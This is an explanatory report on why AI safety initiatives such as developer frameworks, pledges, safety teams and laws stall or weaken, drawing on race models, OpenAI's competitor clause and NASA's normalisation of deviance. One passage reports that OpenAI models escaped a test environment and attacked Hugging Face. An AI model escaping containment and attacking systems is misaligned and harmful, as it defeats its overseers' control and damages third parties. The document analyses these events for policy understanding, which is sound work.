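# Why AI safety initiatives stall or collapse under pressure: organisational and cognitive explanations

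## What AI safety initiatives promise, and what counts as failure

An AI safety initiative is any team, policy, pledge, oversight body or law set up to reduce harm from artificial intelligence. The harms include AI models that help amateurs make biological weapons, models that break into computer systems, and models that their makers can no longer control. Developers, the companies that build AI models, began publishing formal safety policies in September 2023. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind all have one, and governments have added summits, pledges and laws.

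Many AI safety initiatives have not lasted in the form first announced. Developers have broken up safety teams, loosened the wording of policies and missed their own deadlines, and governments have postponed or dropped rules. The people involved often seem to have meant what they promised, which is why the pattern needs explaining. Sociologists, psychologists and researchers who study industrial accidents offer competing explanations. Weighing these requires some agreement on what the initiatives promised and what would count as breaking those promises.

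### Five kinds of initiative

An internal team's job is to find and reduce the dangers of its own company's models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them.

A safety framework is a developer's public policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

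A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law enforces. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks and, in the extreme case, to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). A pause commitment is a promise to stop training or release until safeguards are ready.

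An oversight board sits above or outside management and reviews its decisions. At OpenAI, the board of directors' Safety and Security Committee can demand reports from executives, and the board can reverse their decisions. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that only three of the twelve frameworks provide for a board-level risk committee.

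California's Senate Bill 53 legally requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues point out that it is not yet clear exactly what counts as a violation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, distinguishes voluntary from required restraint in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), writing that control over a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back.

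These initiatives depend on one another. The Seoul pledge led companies to write frameworks, and California then required them by law. An internal team usually runs the tests that a framework prescribes, and its results may go to a board. A developer can therefore disable its framework without changing it, by reassigning the people who do the testing.

### How a safety framework works

AI safety frameworks rest on what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "if-then commitments", in which a developer decides in advance how it must respond if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability.

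Larkfield begins with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model would become seriously dangerous without new protection. Its chosen threshold is that the model gives people with an undergraduate knowledge of biology substantial help in producing a known pathogen. The threshold is based on a threat model, a plausible account of how the harm would happen.

Next comes the test. Larkfield asks sixty volunteers to plan the production of a harmless stand-in organism. Half of them may search the web, and the other half may also use the model. The framework puts the threshold at a doubling: the model's users must get at least twice as many steps right as the others. Because abilities can jump between tests, it also sets an earlier alert at one and a half times. In March the web group gets 20% of the steps right and the model group 34%, a ratio of 1.7, which sets off the alert. In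 June, after more training, the model group reaches 46%. The ratio is now 2.3, and the model has crossed the threshold. (The test means little unless Larkfield tries hard to bring out what the model can do, for instance by giving it tools and switching off its habit of refusing.)

The framework then requires Larkfield to install filters that block questions about pathogens. Larkfield must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, because a thief who copied them could run it without filters. The filters must limit hired attackers to at most one forbidden answer per thousand attempts. Stelling and colleagues call the measurement of risk a key risk indicator and the measurement of the safeguard a key control indicator. When the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must also meet its threshold.

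Larkfield's attackers succeed nine times in a thousand, so the company holds back the release. Some frameworks require more for the worst dangers. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release for a model with "High" capability, and also during development for one with "Critical" capability.

Managers under pressure could get round this procedure at any step. They could raise the threshold from a doubling to a tripling, run a hurried test with fewer tools, or declare nine in a thousand good enough. They could also release the model and accept the remaining risk, which is the only one of these choices that would look like a broken promise to outsiders.

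Several real developers faced this situation in 2025, when they announced that new models had set off early warnings or that they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. But few real frameworks are as exact as Larkfield's. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting a release in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Stelling and colleagues scored the same twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, the Canadian developer Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining acceptable risk in terms that an outsider could check, and most hedged their pause commitments with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". The scores measure only the text of the frameworks,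 not how careful each company is in practice or whether it follows its own document.

This vagueness makes failures hard to count. Observers can see when a developer breaks a promise to stop at a ratio of 2.0, but they can hardly see when one breaks a promise to "consider appropriate measures". A count of broken promises will therefore tend to make developers that make precise promises look worse than those that make vague ones.

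### What can happen to an initiative

"Collapse" and "failure" cover events that differ a good deal. Seven terms keep them apart.

| Outcome | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Dissolved | The organisation closes the unit or withdraws the promise, and the task lapses or scatters among several teams. |
| Merged | The unit loses its separate existence, but another team takes over its whole task. |
| Starved of resources | The unit survives without the staff, money, computing power or time that its task needs. |
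| Overruled | The unit gives its judgement, and someone with more authority sets it aside. |
| Weakened | The policy, body or law remains but demands less than before. |
| Delayed | The organisation misses or moves the date on which it promised to act, without dropping the promise. |
| Kept | The situation that the promise was made for arises, and the organisation does what it said. |

The last definition is deliberately strict. A company that has promised to pause at a threshold has not yet kept that promise if its models have never come near the threshold. OpenAI has a stronger claim, though only by its own account. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company paused internal training and held back a model, GPT‑6.1 Astra, until it could meet OpenAI's safety standards.

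Some outcomes are easy to observe. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had merged safety and research under one new vice-president in July 2026. Between February and August 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, replaced "would" with "may" in its framework, which weakened the text regardless of what the company did in practice. Delay is also visible, although it can be hard to distinguish from abandonment. The Seoul signatories were to publish their frameworks before a summit in France in early 2025, but in December 2025 METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed six companies without one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

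Starvation and overruling are mostly hidden from outsiders. The Seoul text, as given in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, commits companies to assign "sufficient resources" to safety but gives no figure, so nobody outside can show that a company fell short. Overruling can happen without breaking any rule. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, reviews test results and recommends what to do, but the framework lets the company's leaders decide without it.

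### Failure of the initiative and failure of safety

An initiative's protection can fail while the initiative still exists, or continue after it ends. OpenAI's Preparedness team illustrates both. In July 2026, while the team still existed, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for much of the industry. At the end of the month, according to the Financial Times, OpenAI disbanded the team. In early August, the company slowed work on its next model because the model's hacking ability had reached a critical level, the sort of decision the team had existed to prepare. The Next Web rightly adds that this sequence does not prove the events are connected.

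OpenAI disputes even the word "disbanded", saying that its leads for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement all report to one head of safety. Nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for the work. By the definitions above, the team was dissolved if the work has been scattered and merged if the head of safety keeps it together. The organisation chart alone is not enough to tell which happened.

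So each case raises the questions of whether the initiative survived and whether anyone still did the protective work. Outsiders can usually answer only the first. Keeping a promise doesn't guarantee safety either, since a developer may set its threshold so high that a dangerous model falls below it.

### Why causes are hard to establish

Journalists report a team's closure or a researcher's angry resignation, but seldom a test that ran on schedule. In October 2026, for example, Anthropic completed one of its published safety goals, an automated method for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters, almost three months early. It announced this in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, an archive page that few people outside the field are likely to visit.

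Such selection can badly distort the apparent failure rate. Suppose developers make a hundred safety promises, keep eighty and break twenty. The press reports half of the broken ones and one in twenty of the kept ones. A reader then sees ten failures and four successes, and concludes that about 71% of promises fail, when the true figure is 20%. Selection can also make failure look rarer than it is, because companies publicise their successes and a manager who quietly overrules a safety team has no reason to announce it. Without independent audits, nobody knows which distortion is larger.

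Selective reporting does even more harm to claims about causes. Someone who studies only collapsed initiatives will find competition, haste and commercial ambition behind every one. The same pressures were present when promises held. OpenAI reorganised its Preparedness work and held back GPT‑6.1 Astra within the same few months, while facing the same rivals and the prospect of a stock-market listing. Showing that a pressure causes collapse requires comparing initiatives that collapsed with initiatives that survived, and finding that the pressure differed between them.

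Another difficulty is that a single event often fits several explanations. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that one of them, Mikita Balesni, believes the company dismissed them for putting safety above its near-term interests. Another, Tomek Korbak, said the reason he heard was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. In a statement published in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said it fired them for violating its rules on sensitive information and denied any link to safety concerns. The dismissals could be a case of commercial pressure, of an organisation silencing dissent, of safety staff with no power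 against management, or of ordinary discipline. The internal investigation's findings would help to decide between these explanations, as would a comparison with employees elsewhere in the company who had shared similar material, but OpenAI says it keeps such matters private.

A long record does not make a company's motives easier to judge. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, and Amodei have each listed things the company has done. Calvin's list includes deals for $500 billion of computing power and a new version of the company's framework that drops the old unilateral pause commitment. Amodei's includes the delay of a model called Mythos, support for Senate Bill 53 and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi accepts that the company gave up a good deal in Amodei's examples, but thinks that circumstances forced several of these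 decisions, partly in ways the public could not see. He repeats the point in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replying to Amodei's later claim that Anthropic has often given up revenue for its mission. A sacrifice or retreat that a company could not avoid is weak evidence about its sincerity.

### The explanations on offer

Seven explanations have serious support. Most are compatible, but they differ on where the problem starts and therefore on what would prevent it.

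- Competition: a developer that keeps a costly promise loses ground to rivals that made none, so the promise lasts only while it is cheap.
- Gradual drift: people take a small risk, nothing goes wrong, and the risk becomes the starting point for the next one.
- Policies detached from work: organisations adopt safety policies to satisfy outsiders, and the daily work goes on much as before.
- Impaired judgement: under threat and time pressure decision-makers consider fewer options and fall back on habit.
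- Silence and self-justification: people who have invested in a course of action find reasons to continue, and colleagues with doubts keep them to themselves.
- Lack of power: safety bodies depend on owners, funders and customers whom they cannot overrule.
- Divided politics: the people who want AI to be safer disagree about which dangers matter and what to do, so their coalitions break up before a law takes hold.

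One reply to all seven is that many apparent failures are sensible revisions. Developers wrote their first frameworks before anyone had encountered the dangers they covered, and some of the early thresholds and safeguards were bound to be wrong. All twelve frameworks that METR examined provide for their own revision. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy alone, from the first in September 2023 to version 3.4, so a change by itself proves very little. Some changes add burdens, as when OpenAI began rewriting its framework and introduced new monitoring after the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the compute overhead of that monitoring at about 20%.

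The argument that a developer revised a safety commitment because it learned something is strongest when the developer publishes its reasons along with the new text, as Anthropic did when it gave up its unilateral pause commitment. Without published reasons, Stelling and colleagues argue, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the developer has learned something or is backing away from its commitment, and this doubt matters most when the change comes shortly before the release of a powerful model.

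## The view that competition makes safety promises too costly to keep

On this view, safety promises fail because of what rivals do, and the sincerity of the people who made them matters little. A developer that slows down alone loses customers, investors and staff to developers that carry on. Its promise requires almost no sacrifice when it is announced, because no model is near a dangerous threshold. The sacrifice comes later, when a model approaches that threshold and the developer is supposed to hold back.

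### The commitment problem

Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent. It is the best plan when somebody makes it but not when the time comes to carry it out, even if nothing unforeseen has happened in between. Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary developer from the example above, promises to hold back any model that crosses its biological threshold until the filters work. The promise brings in $50 million at once, through cautious customers and through researchers who would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Larkfield puts the chance that it will ever have to hold a model back at one in ten, and the cost of doing so at $400 million, because customers who cannot have the model will sign with a rival. The expected cost is $40 million, so the promise is worth making, and Larkfield can make it sincerely.

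Two years later, a model crosses the threshold and the filters are not ready. Larkfield has already received the $50 million and keeps it whatever it decides. Waiting would now cost it $400 million, while releasing the model would cost it, say, $150 million through damage to its reputation. A company that considers only money would release the model, and California's fine of at most $1 million per violation would barely change the calculation.

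The argument depends on Larkfield having rivals. Without them, its customers would wait, and the delay might cost only $40 million in postponed sales. That is less than the damage to its reputation, so Larkfield would keep its promise. Outsiders can also make this calculation in advance, and a promise they expect the company to break earns less goodwill.

Even leaders who care only about preventing harm may reason that a less careful rival will release a similar model anyway, so waiting would make the world no safer and would lose them their influence over how others build AI. Amodei (2026) gives a version of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that declining to build the technology deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian states.

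### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models mathematically how competition affects safety. In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random from 0 to μ with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

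A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is large, capability mostly decides the race and a team gains little by taking risks.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All teams then choose the same safety level, and at equilibrium none of them wants to change it. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε changes its prospects in two ways.

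- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in a rival's place is worth s × e to it (s for its own success, minus s(1 − e) for the rival's), so it gains εse/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by ε. It loses ε/n.

Gain and loss balance at s = μ/(ne). Where the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams settle at a safety level of 0.5 and five teams at 0.2, so the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If two teams start at 0.9 and one cuts its safety to 0.89, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. That adds 0.009 to its expected payoff, while the added danger subtracts 0.005. The team therefore gains by cutting, the other follows, and both keep cutting until they reach 0.5. With more teams, safety falls further because each team expects to win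 less often. The danger added by a cut then reduces the team's expected payoff by less, but the cut still raises its chance of winning by as much as before.

The teams themselves are also worse off. At a safety level of 0.5, each of two teams has an expected payoff of 0.25, because it has a 0.5 chance of winning and its AI has a 0.5 chance of working. If both chose complete safety, each would expect 0.5. Both would therefore sign a binding agreement to do so, but without one, each has an incentive to cut safety to improve its chance of winning.

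Halving the enmity to 0.5, or doubling μ, would bring two teams to complete safety and raise the safety of five teams from 0.2 to 0.4. Armstrong and colleagues thought outsiders could do little about μ, which depends mostly on the technology. They had more hope for trust between the teams, joint projects and mergers.

Less intuitively, they find that information about capability can increase the risk of disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, a team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions to stay in the race. If every team knows every other's capability, the strongest only has to stay ahead of the runner-up. Its safety level is then its lead divided by e, which is almost zero in a close race. With μ and e both at 1, either kind of knowledge raises the risk of disaster from 50% to 67% for two teams and from 80% to 83% for five. AI developers now publish test scores with most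 new models, so they are nearer to the case of full knowledge, and rivals can also use the tests on which safety frameworks depend to judge how close the race is. Secrecy is a doubtful remedy because, as the three point out, it hinders the trust that an agreement needs.

Adding competitors can reduce the danger. When each team knows only its own capability and μ is as high as 10, the formulas give a risk of about 1.3% with two hostile teams and 0.5% with five. Under those conditions only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

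These conclusions follow from the model's assumptions and are not based on data. The model assumes a single race with a single winner, in which no customer or court punishes a reckless team. It also assumes that teams choose only once, so it can explain why safety would be low from the start, but the commitment problem is needed to explain why a developer promises more than it later delivers.

### Rivals in the text of a policy

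OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025 to account for competitive pressure. In the competitor clause, OpenAI wrote that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI attached four conditions. It would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the change to its requirements, conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

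The thresholds themselves do not depend on competitors' recent conduct. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model has "High" biological capability if it gives novices meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021, so a competitor's dangerous release in 2025 does not raise the threshold. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The competitor clause is what allows OpenAI to loosen its own requirements in response to a rival's conduct.

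The clause is reasonable in some respects. If terrorists can already use one unprotected model, a second adds less danger than the first did, and a promise that allows for this may survive where an absolute one would not. The company also has to announce that it is using the exception. But every developer can adopt the same clause. Suppose Larkfield's filters let through one forbidden answer per thousand attempts, and a rival releases a model whose filters let through fifty. Larkfield could then let through forty and still be more protective than the rival. Every other developer could do the same, until the least careful one had in effect set the industry's standard. The condition about overall risk might prevent this, but OpenAI assesses that risk itself. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause within a day of the new framework's release.

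OpenAI has since begun to rewrite the framework. But in September 2026, when it declared that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, its *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 announcement.

### The call for coordination

By the summer of 2026, senior figures at the leading developers were making this argument themselves. In July, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement on the prospect that AI will soon automate AI research. It says that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the resulting acceleration. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means of slowing down deliberately. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher,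 added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

The signers did not ask for a pause, and they disagreed about what should happen next. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful. He still signed because he prefers a planned approach to a panicked reaction in a crisis.

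Amodei followed in September with a three-step plan. In the first step, each developer gives independent evaluators continuing access to its training and safety practices, much like an employee's. In the second, developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states, as far as anyone can verify compliance. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei argued that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety research "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In 2023, when an open letter called for a pause, he saw little use for the extra time because the models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

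Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) usefully distinguishes the first step of this plan, which binds only the company making the promise, from the other two, which also bind its competitors. It considers the first step credible because the company must give up money, confidentiality and managerial freedom. Yet evaluators with desks and laptops need not slow a company down much. Anthropic took on alone a measure it could sustain but made slowing down depend on others, as a company would if the competition view were right. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes another passage of the essay, in which Amodei prefers regulation of all American frontier developers because it covers "even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". By November Amodei had outlined legislation that includes a speed limit on AI systems that build their own successors.

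### When holding back makes sense

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that competition can, but need not, lead developers to invest too little in safety. In their account, whether a developer should cooperate depends on how much it trusts the others to cooperate and on what it stands to gain or lose under each combination of choices. Some invented payoffs for Larkfield show how much the answer depends on these two factors.

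| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield holds back | 10 | 1 |
| Larkfield races | 12 | 4 |

Larkfield does better by racing, whether the rival holds back (12 against 10) or races (4 against 1). If the rival's payoffs are the same, both race and get 4, although both could have had 10 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the AI companies. Suppose that customers, courts or regulators punish a developer that races while others hold back, so that the payoff of 12 falls to 8. Larkfield's better choice then depends on what it expects the rival to do, and it should hold back if it thinks the rival is more than 60% likely to do the same.

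Some developers claim to be in the second situation. An article in Lawfare quotes a leading developer as expecting to "slow down or temporarily pause" if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. A company in a true prisoner's dilemma would have no reason to keep that promise, since it would gain most by racing while its rivals paused. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed the July letter because it helps to establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. That matters if each company's willingness to coordinate depends on how willing it thinks the others are.

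American antitrust law forbids many agreements between competitors. In *AI Pacing Agreements*, the law firm Holland & Knight warns that courts could treat a joint slowdown among AI companies as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing exemptions offer only partial protection. However, according to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety.

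Verification is the harder obstacle. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares a speed limit on self-improving AI with the 1963 nuclear treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground, because nobody could detect underground tests from a distance. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks like one where it is answering routine questions. Embedded evaluators might solve this among companies that admit them, but they do not reassure an American developer about a Chinese developer that keeps them out.

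### Talk of a race as a cause of racing

Some critics think the competition view helps produce the behaviour it explains. Anthropic's strategy is to stay near the front so that its safety practices influence others, and thezvi objects that this induces the others to race. Heads of government can have the same effect. The New Indian Express quotes Donald Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins", and sets the remark beside a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute on two-player races. In that model, an agreement is rational under fewer conditions as the winner's advantage grows, so a politician who describes the prize as everything makes agreement harder.

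Armstrong and colleagues' model leads to a similar conclusion. In it, enmity (e) is an attitude rather than a fact about the technology. With μ = 1, if talk of victory and defeat raises e from 0.5 to 1, two teams that would have chosen complete safety choose a safety level of 0.5 instead, though neither has become more capable.

Defenders of the competition view can accept this criticism and still point out that the stakes are partly real. The Times of Israel notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both been heading for potentially record-breaking stock-market listings, and investors will compare their growth whatever words politicians use. A company that stops talking about a race also remains exposed if its rivals keep racing. The criticism does weaken any claim that the race is inevitable. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition produces a race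 to the bottom, but thinks regulation can reshape the incentives behind it. Airlines illustrate this possibility. They compete hard, but people do not tolerate airline crashes in the way they tolerate serious AI failures, as the former US security official Nick Reese told the Associated Press.

### Rivals under the same pressure

Developers in the same market treat their safety promises differently, which suggests that competition does not decide whether they keep them. In the comparison by Stelling and colleagues, Anthropic's framework ranked first, far ahead of Cohere's. OpenAI held back GPT‑6.1 Astra while its competitors were still releasing models. The developer with the highest score has not fallen behind, either. By Karpf's account, Anthropic was winning the race in September 2026, with two consecutive profitable quarters.

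Amodei calls his explanation for this the "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, it asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice, and customers sometimes influence them in a similar way. If he is right, an advantage in hiring makes up for part of the competitive disadvantage of safety. His evidence is his own experience as the head of the company that benefits. thezvi likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates cite a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead other companies to overestimate how much the practice matters.

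The differences between developers are compatible with the race model, because developers hold different positions in the race. When all developers know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level rises with its lead. With e = 1, a lead of 0.6 allows a safety level of 0.6, and a lead of 0.1 allows only 0.1. Amodei says that the Race to the Top works best for the company in front. On this reading, a leader's good conduct is weak evidence of what it would do if a rival drew level, and Anthropic's later withdrawal of its unilateral pause commitment is at least consistent with that.

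A leading company also has an interest in attributing its conduct to competition. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) describes Amodei's plan as raising rivals' costs, in which a burden that a company has accepted becomes an advantage once the state imposes it on everyone. The American Conservative adds that only rich, established companies could afford the burden, and reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That sum is both a sign of commitment and a barrier to smaller firms, so it can support either side. Competitive pressure may still be real, but the suspicion of self-interest is a reason to give less weight to what executives say about the pressure and more to what they do when it is strong.

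If Karpf is right about who was winning, OpenAI held back a model in 2026 while it was behind, when a simple theory of competition predicts that it would hurry. Its experience of danger had changed. Axios reported that Altman called the attack on Hugging Face the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He said afterwards that developers might have to slow down to give society time to adapt. The KU Leuven preprint describes a comparable case, in which the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. According to the New Indian Express, the sprint ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as more damaging, and cutting off its supply of chips does not have the same effect.

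## The view that organisations slowly come to accept greater risk

If Larkfield released its model because waiting would cost more, its managers would know they were breaking a promise. Sociologists use the term "amoral calculators" for people who knowingly trade safety for gain. Many studies of industrial disasters describe a less deliberate process, in which people gradually accept a practice that breaks a safety norm because nothing has yet gone wrong. In *Theorizing disaster*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004) calls this the normalisation of deviance.

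Suppose the filters for Larkfield's next model let through 1.2 forbidden answers per thousand attempts, when the limit is one. The managers consider this close enough, the release goes smoothly, and they judge the following model against 1.2 instead. If the rate rises by a fifth with each release, the tenth model will let through about six per thousand. The rate will have risen sixfold without anyone approving an increase of that size or any competitor forcing it.

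### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

Vaughan developed the idea by studying the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between them. In a 1977 test, a joint opened under pressure, although its designers had expected it to close. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA, reported that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, did not believe the movement would cause significant problems.

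In November 1981, after the shuttle's second flight, inspectors found that hot gas had eroded an O-ring it was never supposed to touch, to a depth of 0.053 inches. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported in 1986 that NASA and Thiokol responded to such damage by increasing the amount they considered acceptable. Vaughan found that, launch after launch, engineers treated the damage as a sign of danger, analysed it, and concluded that the risk was acceptable. Each time the shuttle returned, the flight became a precedent for the next decision. Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* quotes her as saying that NASA's staff "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk".

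The warnings grew more serious. In December 1982, NASA formally recognised that the joint had no reliable backup if the first O-ring failed. In July 1985, after erosion had reached a second O-ring, NASA imposed a launch constraint, a status for problems serious enough to justify not launching. The manager of the booster project then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. By January 1986, engineers had found erosion after 14 of the 24 missions, including nine of the last ten, as Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023) recount in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*.

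The day before the Challenger launch, forecasters expected about 26 degrees Fahrenheit (−3°C) at the pad. Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53 degrees, the lowest temperature at any earlier launch, because they had too little data on how the seals behaved in greater cold. NASA's reviews normally required a contractor to certify that its equipment was ready to fly, but that evening NASA's managers asked for evidence that the cold made it unsafe. Thiokol's managers left the conference call to confer. Allan McDonald of Thiokol told the Presidential Commission that they came back, judged the temperature data "inconclusive", and therefore recommended a launch. Under the normal burden of proof, inconclusive data would have been a reason to wait.

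### Why Vaughan gave up on the amoral calculator

Vaughan chose Challenger because she wanted an example of organisational misconduct. The Presidential Commission had listed apparent rule violations, and she picked the three most controversial for close study. She found in NASA's records that all three actions had complied with the rules. In one case, NASA had formally waived a launch constraint that the Commission thought it had ignored, and the signed waiver recorded an extra engineering review. The phrase "acceptable risk", which had shocked one member of the Commission, appeared in risk assessments throughout the shuttle programme, because NASA had decided before the first flight that some danger would always remain.

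NASA was willing to postpone launches. It had delayed Challenger three times and the flight before it seven times, and the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had once caused a two-month delay. Budget cuts and an ambitious schedule still mattered, but mainly because they made compromises between cost, schedule and safety look like ordinary engineering.

Vaughan argues that nobody intervened because of structural secrecy, meaning that division of labour and hierarchy keep danger signs from decision-makers without anyone hiding them. NASA reviewed each launch at four levels. At the lowest, engineers argued for whole days over thick packages of charts. By the top level, the review was down to two pages and ten minutes and no longer included the contradictory data. Strong words had also lost their effect; when the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned of "catastrophe" in 1985, he was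 using an official category that covered more than 700 shuttle parts.

The Presidential Commission put more weight on missing information. It found that the most senior managers did not know about the six waivers, and thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. Vaughan replies that everyone knew about the recurring damage, and that what mattered was how they understood it. If the Commission is right, an AI developer can protect itself by giving its safety staff a direct line to the chief executive. This may not help if Vaughan is right, because the chief executive may hear the warning and still find the risk as acceptable as everyone else does.

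When Vaughan sent her manuscript to the people she had interviewed, only Boisjoly objected to her interpretation, saying, "You make us sound like puppets." His objection had merit, because seven of the fifteen working engineers on the conference call opposed the launch, so NASA's culture did not determine everyone's judgement. Yet Boisjoly had also helped to normalise the erosion. He testified that he was comfortable flying with it in conditions for which he had data, and he objected when the cold went beyond that data. Vaughan's theory explains his years of acceptance better than it explains why managers overrode him that evening.

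The loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 strengthens Vaughan's case. Insulating foam had broken off the fuel tank on at least 30 earlier missions, and NASA had downgraded the problem only months before a piece of foam fatally damaged the wing. In a comparison of the two disasters, Vaughan recalls that the shuttle programme manager held up a piece of foam a few days after the accident and discounted it as a probable cause, saying "We were comfortable with it". She had predicted that replacing people would not prevent another accident, and few of the top managers from 1986 were still in their posts when Columbia was lost. NASA later reorganised its safety oversight.

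### A boundary that nobody can see

In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen offered a more general model of drift. He imagined all the ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. The organisation goes bankrupt beyond the first, the staff have more work than they can bear beyond the second, and accidents happen beyond the third. Managers push the work away from the first boundary by cutting costs, and staff push it away from the second by looking for easier methods. Both tend to move it towards the third.

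People feel costs and workload every day, but they often discover the limit of safe operation only by crossing it. Until then, each saving seems to have left safety unaffected. In Rasmussen's model, an organisation can therefore drift towards that limit without a reckless manager or a bad decision. Stopping the drift requires lasting pressure in the opposite direction, and a safety campaign that ends while the other pressures continue will only delay it.

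Several layers of protection can make the boundary harder to see. Suppose Larkfield has three independent safeguards against dangerous answers, each run by a different team. Each safeguard misses one dangerous answer in ten, so together they miss one in a thousand. Without consulting the others, each team cuts spending in a way that doubles its own safeguard's miss rate. Each expects the overall rate to rise to two in a thousand, because it assumes that the other two safeguards are unchanged. The actual rate is eight in a thousand. As long as no attacker exploits the weaker protection, all three teams will believe that their cuts were harmless.

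### Four mechanisms in AI companies

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) apply this research to AI developers in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. They argue that a company can complete all its safety procedures and still drift towards disaster, and they identify four mechanisms behind the drift. Their evidence is better for some of these mechanisms than for others.

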